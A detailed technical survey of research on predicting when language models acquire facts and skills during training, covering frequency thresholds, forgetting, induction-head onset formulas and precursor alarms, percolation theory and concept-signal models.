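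The experiment tested the formula on models of several sizes, trained on text that included 10,000 biographies with widely varying frequencies. The biographies made up 1% of the text. The threshold was the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. The loss on web text gave $\alpha = 0.283$, so the theory predicted that the threshold would fall as $M^{-1.283}$, where $M$ is the number of parameters. The measured exponent was 1.152. For a model with ten times the parameters, the theory therefore predicts a threshold 19 times lower, compared with 14 times lower in the experiment.

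The prediction is fairly close to the measurement, but the test is not very demanding. An exponent of 1, which would mean the threshold is inversely proportional to size, is only slightly further from the measured value than the theory's prediction is. The theory also predicted only the slope, so the researchers had to find the actual threshold for a given model by experiment. Because of the cost, they didn't repeat most of their runs with other seeds.

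For real facts, Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and took monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often the training text states each fact. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, a fact's popularity had to exceed a threshold before a model knew it, and this threshold generally fell as a power law in model size, with a slope that differed between families. A line fitted to 30 models closely matched models from OLMo, a family left out of the fit. The theory supplied only the shape of the curve, so this successful forecast came from a curve fit.

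The researchers also ran the fit in reverse to estimate GPT-4's size from the facts it got right. They got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. A forecast of the model size at which a given fact appears would presumably have a similar error range, about a factor of six in either direction.

### When a relation becomes linear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a threshold inside the model. For some relations, such as that between a country and its largest city, a single linear formula approximates how the model gets from one name to the other. If the list of numbers $s$ represents the country inside the model, then $Ws + b$ approximates the representation of the city, with the same $W$ and $b$ for nearly every country.

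To check that the model uses this structure, the researchers edited its internal representation of one subject and tested whether the output changed to another subject's answer. They counted a relation as linear if the edits worked more than 90% of the time. They compared this success rate with how often the two names in a pair appeared together in the training text, averaged over all pairs in the relation. For OLMo, they could reconstruct the training text in order, so they had exact counts for eight saved copies of each model.

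The relations became linear at an average of about 1,000 joint appearances in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, about 4,000 in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, and about 2,000 in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Merullo and colleagues found these values by inspection, and no theory predicted them. They don't claim that the joint appearances caused the linear structure, since testing that would require retraining the models on altered text.

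In OLMo, the threshold was about the same from the first checkpoint examined, after 41 billion tokens, to the last, after 2 trillion. A relation that reaches 1,000 appearances in 41 billion tokens is almost 50 times as frequent as one that takes 2 trillion, so this supports the assumption behind $D = \tau/p$ that the total count matters rather than the rate. Gu and colleagues found the opposite for their rarest biographies. Both findings can be right if the total count determines onset only for facts that are frequent enough for the model to store at all.

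However, having a linear representation of a relation is different from knowing its facts. The 7-billion-parameter model could name a star's constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples, although the average star and constellation had appeared together only about 21 times in 2 trillion tokens. Edits to that relation worked only 44% of the time. A forecaster who treated 1,000 co-occurrences as the threshold for answering correctly would therefore have predicted far too late an onset for constellations. Perhaps some of the answers are easy to guess, or the text often gives them in a form the search missed.

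### Forgetting between exposures

In the simplest version of the quantum model, the spacing between relevant examples does not matter. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested whether it does by resuming training of partly trained OLMo models and inserting passages about invented people and events. Some passages were repeated verbatim ten times, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different words, and some appeared only once.

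Each exposure raised the probability of the right answer within a few dozen steps, and then part of the gain faded. The share that remained fell by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points each time the number of steps since the last exposure grew tenfold, assuming the researchers' logarithms are base 10, which fits their other figures. Extrapolating this trend suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model, midway through training, would lose the whole gain after roughly 90 billion tokens.

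Chang and colleagues conclude that there is a longest useful interval between exposures. The model would completely forget a fact that came up less often before seeing it again, so it would never learn it, however long the training. They call this threshold theoretical and didn't test it with facts spaced that far apart. They tracked forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, and the estimate of 90 billion assumes that the line stays straight for 14 times as long. Estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model ranged from about 70 billion to more than a trillion tokens, depending on the stage of training and the kind of question. Most were lower for the 1-billion-parameter model.

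Cutting the number of sequences per training step by a factor of 16 made the estimated interval dozens of times shorter. Gu and colleagues varied this number over only a fourfold range and found no comparable effect, so it's unclear how well the estimate applies to other training recipes.

Onset is also harder to define because models can forget facts they have learned. *LMEnt* (2025) therefore counts both the facts a model learned and those it forgot in each 20,000-step interval.

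### A worked forecast

Suppose two names appear together in 2 passages per billion tokens, and the threshold is the 1,000 joint appearances that Merullo and colleagues measured in the larger OLMo model. The onset is then at

$$D = \frac{1{,}000}{2 \times 10^{-9}} = 5 \times 10^{11}$$

or 500 billion tokens. With the smaller model's threshold of 4,000, it is 2 trillion. (Both thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so a single fact could easily be off by a large factor.)

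The count has to use the same unit as the threshold. If only a third of joint appearances state the fact, as in Kandpal and colleagues' sample, a threshold of 1,000 joint appearances is equivalent to about 330 statements. For a fact stated twice per billion tokens, dividing 1,000 by that rate would put the onset at 500 billion tokens instead of about 165 billion.

Paraphrasing a fact in the training text affects which behavior appears first. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, identical repetition gave the largest immediate gains, especially for the exact sentence, but the model usually lost those gains faster. By the end, the model had learned the fact about equally well with either kind of repetition. With paraphrased passages, it recognized a reworded version of the fact almost as well as the original. So if most of the passages are copies of one sentence, the model should be able to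 recite that sentence before it can answer a reworded question. Paraphrasing had an inconsistent effect on how far apart exposures could be before the model forgot the fact. Early in training, a reworded fact would have survived for about 275 billion tokens after varied exposures and 70 billion after identical ones, but midway through training the two figures were nearly equal.

At 2 passages per billion tokens, the fact comes up about every 120 steps, and the model loses nearly half of its gain from each exposure before the next one. If each exposure's contribution vanished after 90 billion tokens, no more than about 180 exposures could contribute at any one time, and the total would never reach 1,000. But Merullo and colleagues found relations that became linear at even lower rates. Either forgetting slows down beyond the range that Chang and colleagues measured, or repeated exposures make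 a fact more durable.

Gu and colleagues' results also imply a minimum model size for learning a fact. Their 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies at around 10 appearances per billion tokens. With their measured exponent of 1.152, a fact that appears 2 times per billion tokens would need a model of about 300 million parameters. The forecast for smaller models should be that they never learn the fact.

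For rarer facts, the methods' predictions differ much more. For a fact that comes up once in 200 billion tokens, the simple formula puts the onset at 200 trillion tokens. According to the forgetting estimate for the 7-billion-parameter model, it never appears. Extrapolating Gu and colleagues' threshold suggests that it could appear in a model with about 50 billion parameters, given enough training. Nobody has run the experiment that would decide between these predictions, and many facts that people might want to forecast are this rare.

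### Frequent numbers and general procedures

Counting how often numbers appear in the training text might also help predict accuracy on arithmetic, since numbers are easy to find in text. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested arithmetic and unit conversion in models trained on The Pile. The models did better on problems with numbers that were common in that text. In some cases, accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms was more than 70 percentage points higher than on the least frequent tenth.

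A model with a reliable general method for adding would do about equally well on 24 and 37, however often each appears in the training text. The gap suggests that these models depended heavily on having seen particular numbers. It doesn't show that they memorized the answers, because a model could have a general method that works poorly on numbers it represents badly.

A forecast of when a model will be able to add depends heavily on whether it memorizes each sum separately or learns a procedure. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another. If the model memorizes, the relevant frequency is how often the text states one particular sum. Every addition in the text counts as practice if the model learns a procedure, so the frequency is thousands of times higher on average. The predicted onset differs by the same factor, and the text doesn't indicate which of the two a model will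 learn.

Gu and colleagues ran two experiments in which memorization couldn't explain success. In one, models learned to calculate the slope of a line between two points. Training covered less than 5% of the possible problems, yet a model got 60% of randomly chosen ones right. In the other, models learned to find the largest of 30 numbers, a task with $10^{60}$ possible lists. A 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 lists, repeated many times. Both tasks had thresholds in model size and in the share of training text given to the task, much like those for biographies.

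So frequency can affect when a model learns a procedure as well as when it learns a fact. But these were narrow tasks with worked solutions in a few fixed formats, and the researchers knew the frequency because they had written every example.

### Why skills are hard to count

To control the frequency in the slope experiment, Gu and colleagues removed every document containing the word "slope" from a collection of mathematical web pages and put their own examples in place of those documents. That was enough for an experiment, but counting documents that contain the word wouldn't accurately measure how often ordinary text explains the calculation. A page can explain it using "gradient" or "rise over run" instead, and another can use "slope" to mean a ski run.

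The correlation between frequency and linear structure is weaker even for some relations much simpler than a calculation. When Merullo and colleagues tried their method on eight commonsense relations, such as the one between an activity and the type of person who does it, the correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.82 for facts. They point out that passages containing both "researching history" and "historian" are a small part of the text from which a model could learn what a historian is.

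It is also unclear what should count as one exposure. A model presumably learns more from a page that works through a slope problem step by step than from one that gives only the answer. A page about fractions that never mentions lines may also help, because calculating a slope ends in a division. A forecaster would have to weight each kind of text, and finding the right weights would probably require training models on different mixtures and comparing the results, in which case the forecast would no longer come from the text alone.

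Some skills correspond to patterns that a program can find without understanding the text. For example, a program can count the opportunities for copying a repeated sequence by checking whether the same tokens occurred earlier.

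## Induction heads, whose onset was predicted and checked

Copying a repeated sequence is also one of the few language model skills whose mechanism researchers understand well. The mechanism consists of attention heads, the transformer components that let each position in a text draw information from earlier positions. Each head computes weights that determine how much it takes from each of those positions. The heads that do the copying are called induction heads, and researchers have tried, both before and during training, to predict when they will appear.

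### A circuit of two heads

Suppose each word is one token, and a story that has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" has just reached "Mrs" again. A transformer can predict "Dursley" with two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, adds to each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before. The second, the induction head, attends to the position whose record matches the current token, which here is the position of "Dursley", and raises the probability of that word. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

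Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tested for induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) using a sequence of random tokens repeated twice, so that memorized phrases couldn't help. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and must make the model more likely to predict that token next. Its prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to that earlier token.

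They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before this window, the loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 below the loss on the 50th. Afterward, the difference was about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes.

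The change produced a visible bump in the average loss curve. Most skills affect far too few tokens to do that, but repetition is very common in text. The change also made some predictions worse. After several mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models assigned a lower probability to the first "Mrs Potter" than they had before the change.

One-layer models never formed induction heads, as the mechanism predicts, because a head can't use the output of another head in its own layer. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture to give every head direct access to information about the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models also got better at using earlier text, and deeper models improved sooner. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the benefit of earlier text disappeared. For large models they had only correlations, sometimes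 from as few as 15 saved copies of a model. The evidence is therefore strong that induction heads copy repeated sequences, but weaker that they account for most of what large models learn from their context.

### An equation for the onset

Earlier studies reported that induction heads form after anywhere from 64 million to several billion training tokens. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that two training settings, batch size $B$ and context size $C$, explain most of this range. $B$ is the number of sequences the model processes before each parameter update, and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence.

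They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, with many combinations of $B$ and $C$. For each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and took the onset to be the point where this score began to rise. They added six Pythia models and fitted a formula to the 35 onsets. The number of updates before induction heads appear is

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

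Each update uses $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens at onset is

$$N = UBC = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

The correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986. Adding model size to the formula didn't improve it.

For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048, the formula gives an onset of about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured induction in public copies of Pythia at three sizes, from 70 million to 410 million parameters. The induction score was 0.019 after 1.07 billion tokens and 0.93 in the next saved copy, after 2.1 billion. The formula is therefore too early by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6. The Pythia models were among those used to fit the formula, so this result is not a forecast of onset, though an error of this size would be good for one.

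The correlation of 0.986 also makes the formula look more accurate than it is. The predicted and observed token counts both contain the factor $BC$, which is about 4,000 times larger in the largest configuration than in the smallest, so even a crude guess at the number of updates would produce a high correlation. Aoyama and colleagues also ran a more demanding check, fitting the formula to four fifths of the models and predicting the number of updates for the rest. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, depending on which models they held out. That is still good, although the held-out models were trained in much the same way as the others.

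The formula seems to go wrong at large context sizes. Aoyama and colleagues ran six configurations with three seeds each, and the average onsets were within a factor of 1.6 of the formula's predictions. The largest error was at a batch size of 16 and a context size of 2,048. Doubling the context from 1,024 should have cut the number of updates before onset by 35%, but it cut them by only about 11%. In another set of runs, with a batch size of 128, the largest contexts seemed to delay the onset.

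The first generation of OLMo, which wasn't among the models used to fit the formula, trained on about 4 million tokens per update. For that update size, the formula predicts onset at 1 to 1.5 billion tokens, depending on how the tokens are divided between batch and context. Howe found that OLMo had begun to copy random sequences after 8 billion tokens but was still below his threshold, which it passed by 12 billion. His threshold marks a later stage of learning than the formula does, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of more than fivefold is a reason not to trust the formula far from the models it was fitted to.

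### Why the number of examples is not enough

In the quantum model, a skill appears once the training data contain $\tau$ relevant examples. At a given frequency of repetition, induction heads should then form after the same number of tokens whatever the batch size. Instead, with a context size of 1,024, they appeared after about 53 million tokens when the batch size was 16 and about 430 million when it was 512. So $\tau$ was eight times larger at the larger batch size, for the same skill in the same kind of text. The number of updates also changed, falling from about 3,200 to 800. Larger batches make each update more useful, but by much less than the increase in batch size.

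A value of $\tau$ measured in one training run would therefore give the wrong onset for a run with a different batch size. Predictions about the facts in the previous section may have the same problem, because Chang and colleagues' estimate of forgetting depended heavily on the number of sequences per training step.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives a prediction for how context length affects onset, using a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task. The paper proves that training moves the parameters in only 19 independent directions, and finds in experiments that three of these account for the formation of an induction head. Within those three, training time grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context should therefore quadruple the training time, whereas the fitted formula gives 35% fewer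 updates.

The theory and the formula probably describe different effects of a longer context. In the minimal task, a longer context mainly makes the right position harder to find. In ordinary text, it also provides more tokens per update and more repetition within each sequence, both of which help. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that these benefits level off while the search keeps getting harder, which would explain why their formula fails at large context sizes.

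Experiments by Baherwani and colleagues support the idea that the search is the difficult part. They trained small transformers to predict rows of colored cells, where the next color of each cell depends only on that cell and its two neighbors. Longer rows delayed learning, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed each head's attention toward the relevant cells, the delay shrank to about 100 steps at every length.

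### Repetition affects whether the heads form

If the settings of the run determine when induction heads form, the text could still determine whether they do. To test this, Aoyama and colleagues divided web text into chunks of 64 tokens and varied the share of chunks in which some pair of adjacent tokens occurred twice. When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply, but it had no significant effect on when the rise began. (The runs with more repetition did tend to start earlier, and with so few mixtures the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.)

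They then generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, so that they could set two quantities separately. One, which they call frequency, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. The other, reliability, is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. Across 60 models, a fairly clear boundary separated the combinations that produced induction heads from those that didn't:

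$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of those repeats have to be followed by the same token as before. If half of tokens are repeats, 20% is enough.

Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not with the two values swapped. Copying would give the right answer on 3% of tokens in both cases, but in the second it would also give a wrong answer nine times as often as a right one. The quantum model's use frequency counts only the tokens on which a skill helps, so the theory treats the two texts as identical. A forecaster would also need to count the tokens on which the skill gives a wrong answer.

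This boundary doesn't carry over to real text. In 64-token chunks of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, about 17% of tokens were repeats, and only 7% of those were followed by the same token as before. That is far below the boundary, yet models trained on this text with a context size of 64 did form induction heads. One likely reason is that repetition in real text is uneven, whereas every word in the artificial text had the same repetition rate. A person's first name may predict the surname almost perfectly, while "the" predicts very little, so even a low average can include cases from which a model can learn.

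### Does model size matter?

Aoyama and colleagues found no detectable effect of model size on onset. Their 95% confidence interval for a model ten times larger runs from 26% fewer updates to 33% more. But in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, with ten seeds per size, larger Pythia models on average learned earlier to continue a repeated sequence, and some of the smallest never learned to. All fifty runs used the same batch and context sizes, so the formula would give them all the same onset.

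The results differ partly because the two groups measured different behaviors. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the best head began to attend to the right place. Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the correct token became the model's top choice on one particular prompt, a long string followed by all but the last token of its copy. A model can have an induction head and still fail this test, because other parts of the network may favor a different token. Baherwani and colleagues also ran an easier test, in which the models only had to complete "atten-" with "tion" after seeing the word once. Even the small models passed it early in training, which is much closer to what Aoyama and colleagues found.

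The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, though. Aoyama and colleagues repeated their analysis using the accuracy of the model's top prediction on random sequences, and model size still made no significant difference to the onset. But they again defined onset as the start of the rise, so size could still affect how quickly a model goes from its first correct predictions to solving a long and specific prompt.

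The two studies also covered different model sizes. Baherwani and colleagues included Pythia models with 14 and 31 million parameters, while the smallest model that Aoyama and colleagues trained had 50 million. Aoyama and colleagues also left configurations in which no induction heads formed out of their fit, so their formula can predict when induction heads form, but not whether they will. A minimum model size for reliable copying would be compatible with both sets of results.

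Most plausibly, model size has little effect on when induction heads start to form, at least above some minimum size, but a larger effect on whether and when a model uses them well enough to answer a difficult prompt correctly. Tracking the prefix-matching score in Baherwani and colleagues' fifty runs would test this. If the score started to rise much later in the small models, this explanation would be wrong.

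Baherwani and colleagues have some evidence about what holds the smaller models back. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved copy of a model that could do a task and imposed them on the copy saved just before. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy mainly lacked the right attention patterns. In their artificial tasks, adding heads consistently improved learning. They suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to have one that does. If so, model size would matter most for patterns that are hard to learn.

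### Chance differences between runs

If learning a skill depends on a search of this kind, some runs will succeed early and others late or never. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. One-layer models never managed the longer sums. At three layers, a group of successful runs appeared quite suddenly, well separated from the failures. But the most common result jumped only at a larger size, when the growing share of successful runs outnumbered the failures.

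So a skill may have two onsets in model size, the smallest size at which any run learns it and the size at which a typical run does. A developer who trains only one model at each size can't tell them apart, and could wrongly conclude that small models lack the capacity for the skill.

More scale doesn't always remove the split. Zhao and colleagues trained other small transformers to turn statements into questions, on examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler word-order rule. Three-layer models applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, models from most seeds applied the correct rule to nearly every test sentence, but models from a few seeds applied the word-order rule just as consistently.

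The average loss does not predict such splits. In the multiple-choice experiment described in the first section, losses on the training data formed a single smooth distribution and did not distinguish the two groups of models. Even a perfect forecast of the average loss could not have identified which runs would fail.

The onset of induction heads seems to vary much less. Aoyama and colleagues trained three seeds for each of six configurations, and the onset typically varied by 2% to 16% across seeds of the same configuration. For a skill this common and easy to find, a forecast based on the configuration may be nearly as accurate for a single run as for the average.

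### Forecasts from inside a run

Howe tried to predict the remaining variation by watching for the previous-token head. This head is a precursor, meaning an internal component that forms before a behavior (here, induction) and is needed for it. In the saved version of Pythia from just before induction appeared, the precursor had already reached a score of 0.37, about ten times its starting level. In two generations of OLMo, the precursor was also present in a saved version that could not yet copy well.

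Public models usually provide only one run per configuration, so Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their seeds, on an artificial language. He defined onset as the point where repetition lowered the loss on random sequences by at least 2, which means the model gave the right token about seven times the probability it had without repetition. The onsets ranged from 5,650 to 7,400 steps, whereas Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts the same onset for all 30 runs.

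The forecast starts with an alarm when the score of a previous-token head in the first layer reaches 0.10. The rank correlation between alarm time and onset time was 0.977, and the median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to onset. A simple threshold on the training loss had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps. Rank correlation alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of a forecast, because the loss threshold detected the change only as it was happening.

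Before training new models, Howe then set the rule that the onset should come between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,500 gives a window from 6,325 to 6,625. He tested the rule on a wider model trained on less repetitive text, and the onset fell within the window in all 10 runs. On a new artificial language, the onset fell within the window in 9 of 10 runs.

A useful alarm must also not go off when the behavior isn't coming. Howe trained models that could not develop induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and the alarm never went off. He then designed a language to cause false alarms, in which the next token depended partly on the token before the current one. A previous-token head is useful in such a language even if nothing repeats. With this language, the alarm went off in all 10 models that could not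 develop induction.

The precursor was therefore necessary for the behavior but not sufficient, since a model may develop the same component for another purpose. Requiring a second signal as well, a slight early improvement at copying, solved this problem. The combined alarm gave no false positives in either kind of language. In the misleading language, it ranked 10 normal runs in the exact order of their onsets, with a median warning of 1,900 steps.

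The fixed delay of 975 steps turned out to depend on the training speed. Halving the learning rate (the size of each parameter change) or the batch size more than doubled the delay. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm typically came at 84% of the time to onset. He therefore replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one, predicting onset between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time. Onset fell within this window in all five runs of a further blind test with a new learning rate.

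The proportional rule is more general but much less precise. With it, an alarm at step 5,500 gives a window of almost 1,400 steps instead of 300. The 30 onsets in the original experiment spanned only 1,750 steps. So for a developer who has already trained many models the same way, the proportional rule would add little to expecting the usual onset. It would be more useful for a run with new settings.

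These results come from a single-author preprint, and Howe recorded his advance predictions in his own public repository instead of registering them with a third party. The number of runs is also small. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%, and no false alarms in the 33 runs that could not develop induction are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. But Howe froze his rules before the blind tests, deliberately tried to break them and reported several failed predictions, a higher standard than most work on emergence meets.

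### Data, configuration and the run itself

Someone planning to train a small language model could first check how much repetition the training text contains. This could rule out induction heads in extreme cases, such as text with almost no repeated pairs, but it would seldom change the forecast because nearly all ordinary text contains enough repetition. They could then estimate the onset from batch and context size, probably to within a factor of two for a model close to those in the fit. During training, the precursor could narrow this estimate, but only after about five sixths of the time to onset had passed.

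None of these forecasts uses a scaling exponent. The formula has its own exponents, but they describe how batch and context size affect one behavior, and researchers found them by watching that behavior appear in 35 models. The precursor rule also requires knowing how the circuit works. Neither method could have forecast induction heads before anyone had seen one. For most behaviors that people worry about, nobody yet has a known precursor to watch for, like the previous-token head, or a set of training runs known to lack the behavior, which is needed to measure false alarms.

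## Percolation and concept-space models of sudden onset

The forecasts of induction heads relied on earlier observations of induction heads forming. Physicists can sometimes predict a sudden change without having observed it, using only how a system's parts connect. Percolation theory, for example, describes when scattered links join many separate pieces into one large piece. Some researchers have applied it to what a neural network learns. Others have built models in which a behavior appears suddenly because it needs several gradual improvements at once.

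### When scattered links join up

Suppose a text applies $M$ descriptions to $N$ objects, in sentences such as "the man is tall". We can represent the text as a graph with a dot for each object, a dot for each description, and a link between two dots whenever the text applies that description to that object. At first the graph consists of many small, separate pieces. As the text adds links, the pieces merge, and at a certain density of links a large share of the dots quickly ends up in a single piece, called the giant component.

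To find that density, start at one object and follow the links outward. If every possible pair has a probability $p$ of being linked, an object has about $pM$ descriptions, and each of these leads to about $pN$ other objects. Two steps therefore multiply the number of objects reached by $p^2NM$. If this is below 1, the spread soon dies out. If it is above 1, the spread can continue until it covers much of the graph. The threshold is at

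$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{NM}}$$

There are $NM$ possible pairs, so this density corresponds to $\sqrt{NM}$ links. With 1,000 objects and 4,000 descriptions, the giant component appears at about 2,000 links. At 1,500 links, every connected piece is still small. At 2,400 links, the giant component contains about 40% of the objects, and at 4,000 links it contains about 91% of the objects and 60% of the descriptions. Chains of links then connect more than half of the 4 million possible pairs, although only one pair in a thousand appears in the text.

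Those chains could help a model judge combinations it has never seen. Suppose a text says that a man walks, that a man is tall and that a lawyer walks. It never says that a lawyer can be tall, but a chain of three links connects "lawyer" to "tall". If a model can use such chains, its ability to judge new combinations should improve sharply around the percolation threshold.

### A test on an artificial language

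Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues tested this in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), using transformers trained on an artificial language. A grammar produced sentence patterns from parts of speech, and a second set of rules determined which words could appear together. The language had 900 objects and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Each object had a random 15% of the properties in its own class. In most of the training examples the models wrote sentences freely, but in 20% they had to unscramble a sentence or write one containing given words.

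The capability of interest was choosing a description that fits the object. The model learned grammar within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, but its descriptions still fitted only slightly more than 10% of the time, about what random choice among ten classes would give. At around 10,000 steps, this score began to climb steadily, reaching 30% to 35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that a model that merely memorized the pairs it had seen would score about 15%, and 20% at best, so the model must have been judging combinations it had not seen.

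If training reveals new pairs at a steady rate, the number of steps before onset should be proportional to $\sqrt{NM}$. The researchers varied the number of descriptions, $M$, and kept the number of objects, $N$, fixed, so four times as many descriptions should double the time to onset. When they divided the number of steps by $\sqrt{M}$, the onsets for different values of $M$ lined up, as the theory predicts. The earlier improvement from learning grammar didn't move with $M$, which makes sense because the grammar was the same in every version.

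The theory did much worse on unscrambling sentences that contain descriptions. The onset was proportional to $M^{1.5}$, so four times as many descriptions delayed it eightfold instead of twofold. With 1,800 objects instead of 900, the exponent for unscrambling rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for choosing descriptions stayed at 0.5. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for the unscrambling result, but they suspect that learning to unscramble interacts with other things the model is learning. So percolation predicted how the onset would shift for choosing descriptions, the behavior closest to the graph, but not for unscrambling, which builds on it.

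The test also examined only how onset scales. With these numbers of objects and properties, the threshold is about 400 links in each class, or 4,000 in total. Each step used a new batch of sentences, so the model had almost certainly been trained on far more than 4,000 pairs by step 10,000. A forecaster would therefore have to observe one onset before using the formula to predict others, much as forecasting with the quantum model requires a measured value of $\tau$.

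Why the onset comes so late remains unclear. Assuming that a link counts only after the model has seen it several times could explain the delay, but it would also change the exponent. The number of possible links grows with $M$, so the same link takes longer to recur in a larger language. If the model had to see a link twice, the onset would be proportional to about $M^{0.75}$, which doesn't fit the result as well.

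### Brill's model of the data

In Lubana and colleagues' model, links accumulate as the network sees more text, so the network can cross the threshold during training. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) instead uses percolation to describe the data themselves, where the density of links stays fixed during training. Brill represents all possible inputs as points on a grid and links two neighboring points if the same function gives the right output for both. A cluster of linked points is a subtask that a network can learn as a unit.

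Below the percolation threshold, the data split into separate clusters. Their sizes follow a power law up to a limit, above which clusters become extremely rare. At the threshold, the limit disappears and the power law holds for all sizes. Above the threshold, a single cluster dominates. The model thus includes both main theories of scaling exponents, because many clusters of different sizes behave like quanta and a single dominant cluster behaves like Sharma and Kaplan's data manifold.

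Brill's model also gives a value for $\alpha$, which the quantum model leaves as a free parameter. In percolation theory, the $k$-th largest cluster on a grid with six or more dimensions has a size proportional to $k^{-2}$, so $\alpha = 1$. If a network models each cluster easily, the loss should fall as a power law with an exponent of 1 for model capacity and 0.5 for data.

These exponents are hard to compare with measurements. The Chinchilla data exponent is 0.28, or 0.37 in the refit, but Brill's exponents describe an ideal learner, so a lower measured value may only mean that language models learn less efficiently than that. For model size, the predicted exponent is 1 if every parameter adds capacity, or 0.39 if capacity grows only with the network's width, which is close to the measured 0.34. Brill leaves open which assumption about capacity is right.

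The groups of tokens that Michaud and colleagues found in a small Pythia network fell in size roughly as $k^{-1.24}$, much more slowly than $k^{-2}$. Their method underestimated the known exponent on the parity task, but only by about 0.3, which is too little to explain the difference. The slower decline is weak evidence against the model for language, since the method covered only tokens that one small network already predicted well.

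Brill tested his scaling laws on simulated clusters with a nearest-neighbor method, which predicts the value at a new point from the closest training example. The results across 50 simulations matched the theory well. But he gave the method each point's cluster and the exact distances within it, both of which a neural network would have to learn.

The model predicts when a learner begins to improve on a cluster of a given rank. At $\alpha = 1$, the $k$-th cluster first appears in the training data after about $k^2$ examples, so the 1,000th would appear after about a million. The error on that cluster then falls gradually. In the simulations, performance on a cluster first stayed at the level of guessing for between 1 and about 20 examples, and Brill had to fit that number separately for each cluster.

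None of this predicts when a particular behavior will appear, because the model doesn't map behaviors to clusters. Brill expects learners to improve on many clusters in parallel, and suggests that even a behavior that depends on only one cluster might improve without a noticeable jump.

### Concept signal and hidden capabilities

Frequency and connections aren't the only properties of data that could affect timing. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, propose that a network learns a concept faster if the concept makes a bigger difference to the data. They describe what a model has learned as a position in a concept space, where each direction stands for one concept, such as color or size. A concept's signal is the amount by which the data change when only that concept changes:

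$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of the concept and $G$ is the process that turns concept values into data.

Researchers trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked the models for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. Increasing the contrast between red and blue made the models learn color sooner, and increasing the difference between large and small made them learn size sooner. Each type of circle in the training data had the same number of images throughout, so a forecast based on frequency alone would have missed both effects.

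The signal also determined which mistake came first. If size had the stronger signal, the models initially produced small red circles when asked for small blue ones. Later, their output shifted quite suddenly toward the correct combination. Park and colleagues wrote equations that reproduce the shape of these paths, but the equations require as input the time at which the model learns each concept. Concept signal therefore predicts which concept the model learns first, but not how many training steps that takes.

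The researchers also tested two ways of getting the models to produce a small blue circle before ordinary prompts worked. They either added the component for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the prompt or exaggerated the color in the prompt itself. Both methods worked consistently in all five runs after about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary prompts worked only after about 8,000 steps, and in some runs they never did.

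No method worked before 6,000 steps. After that, the main obstacle seems to have been how the model interpreted prompts. When the researchers gave earlier copies of the model the prompt-processing component from a fully trained one, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point as the other methods.

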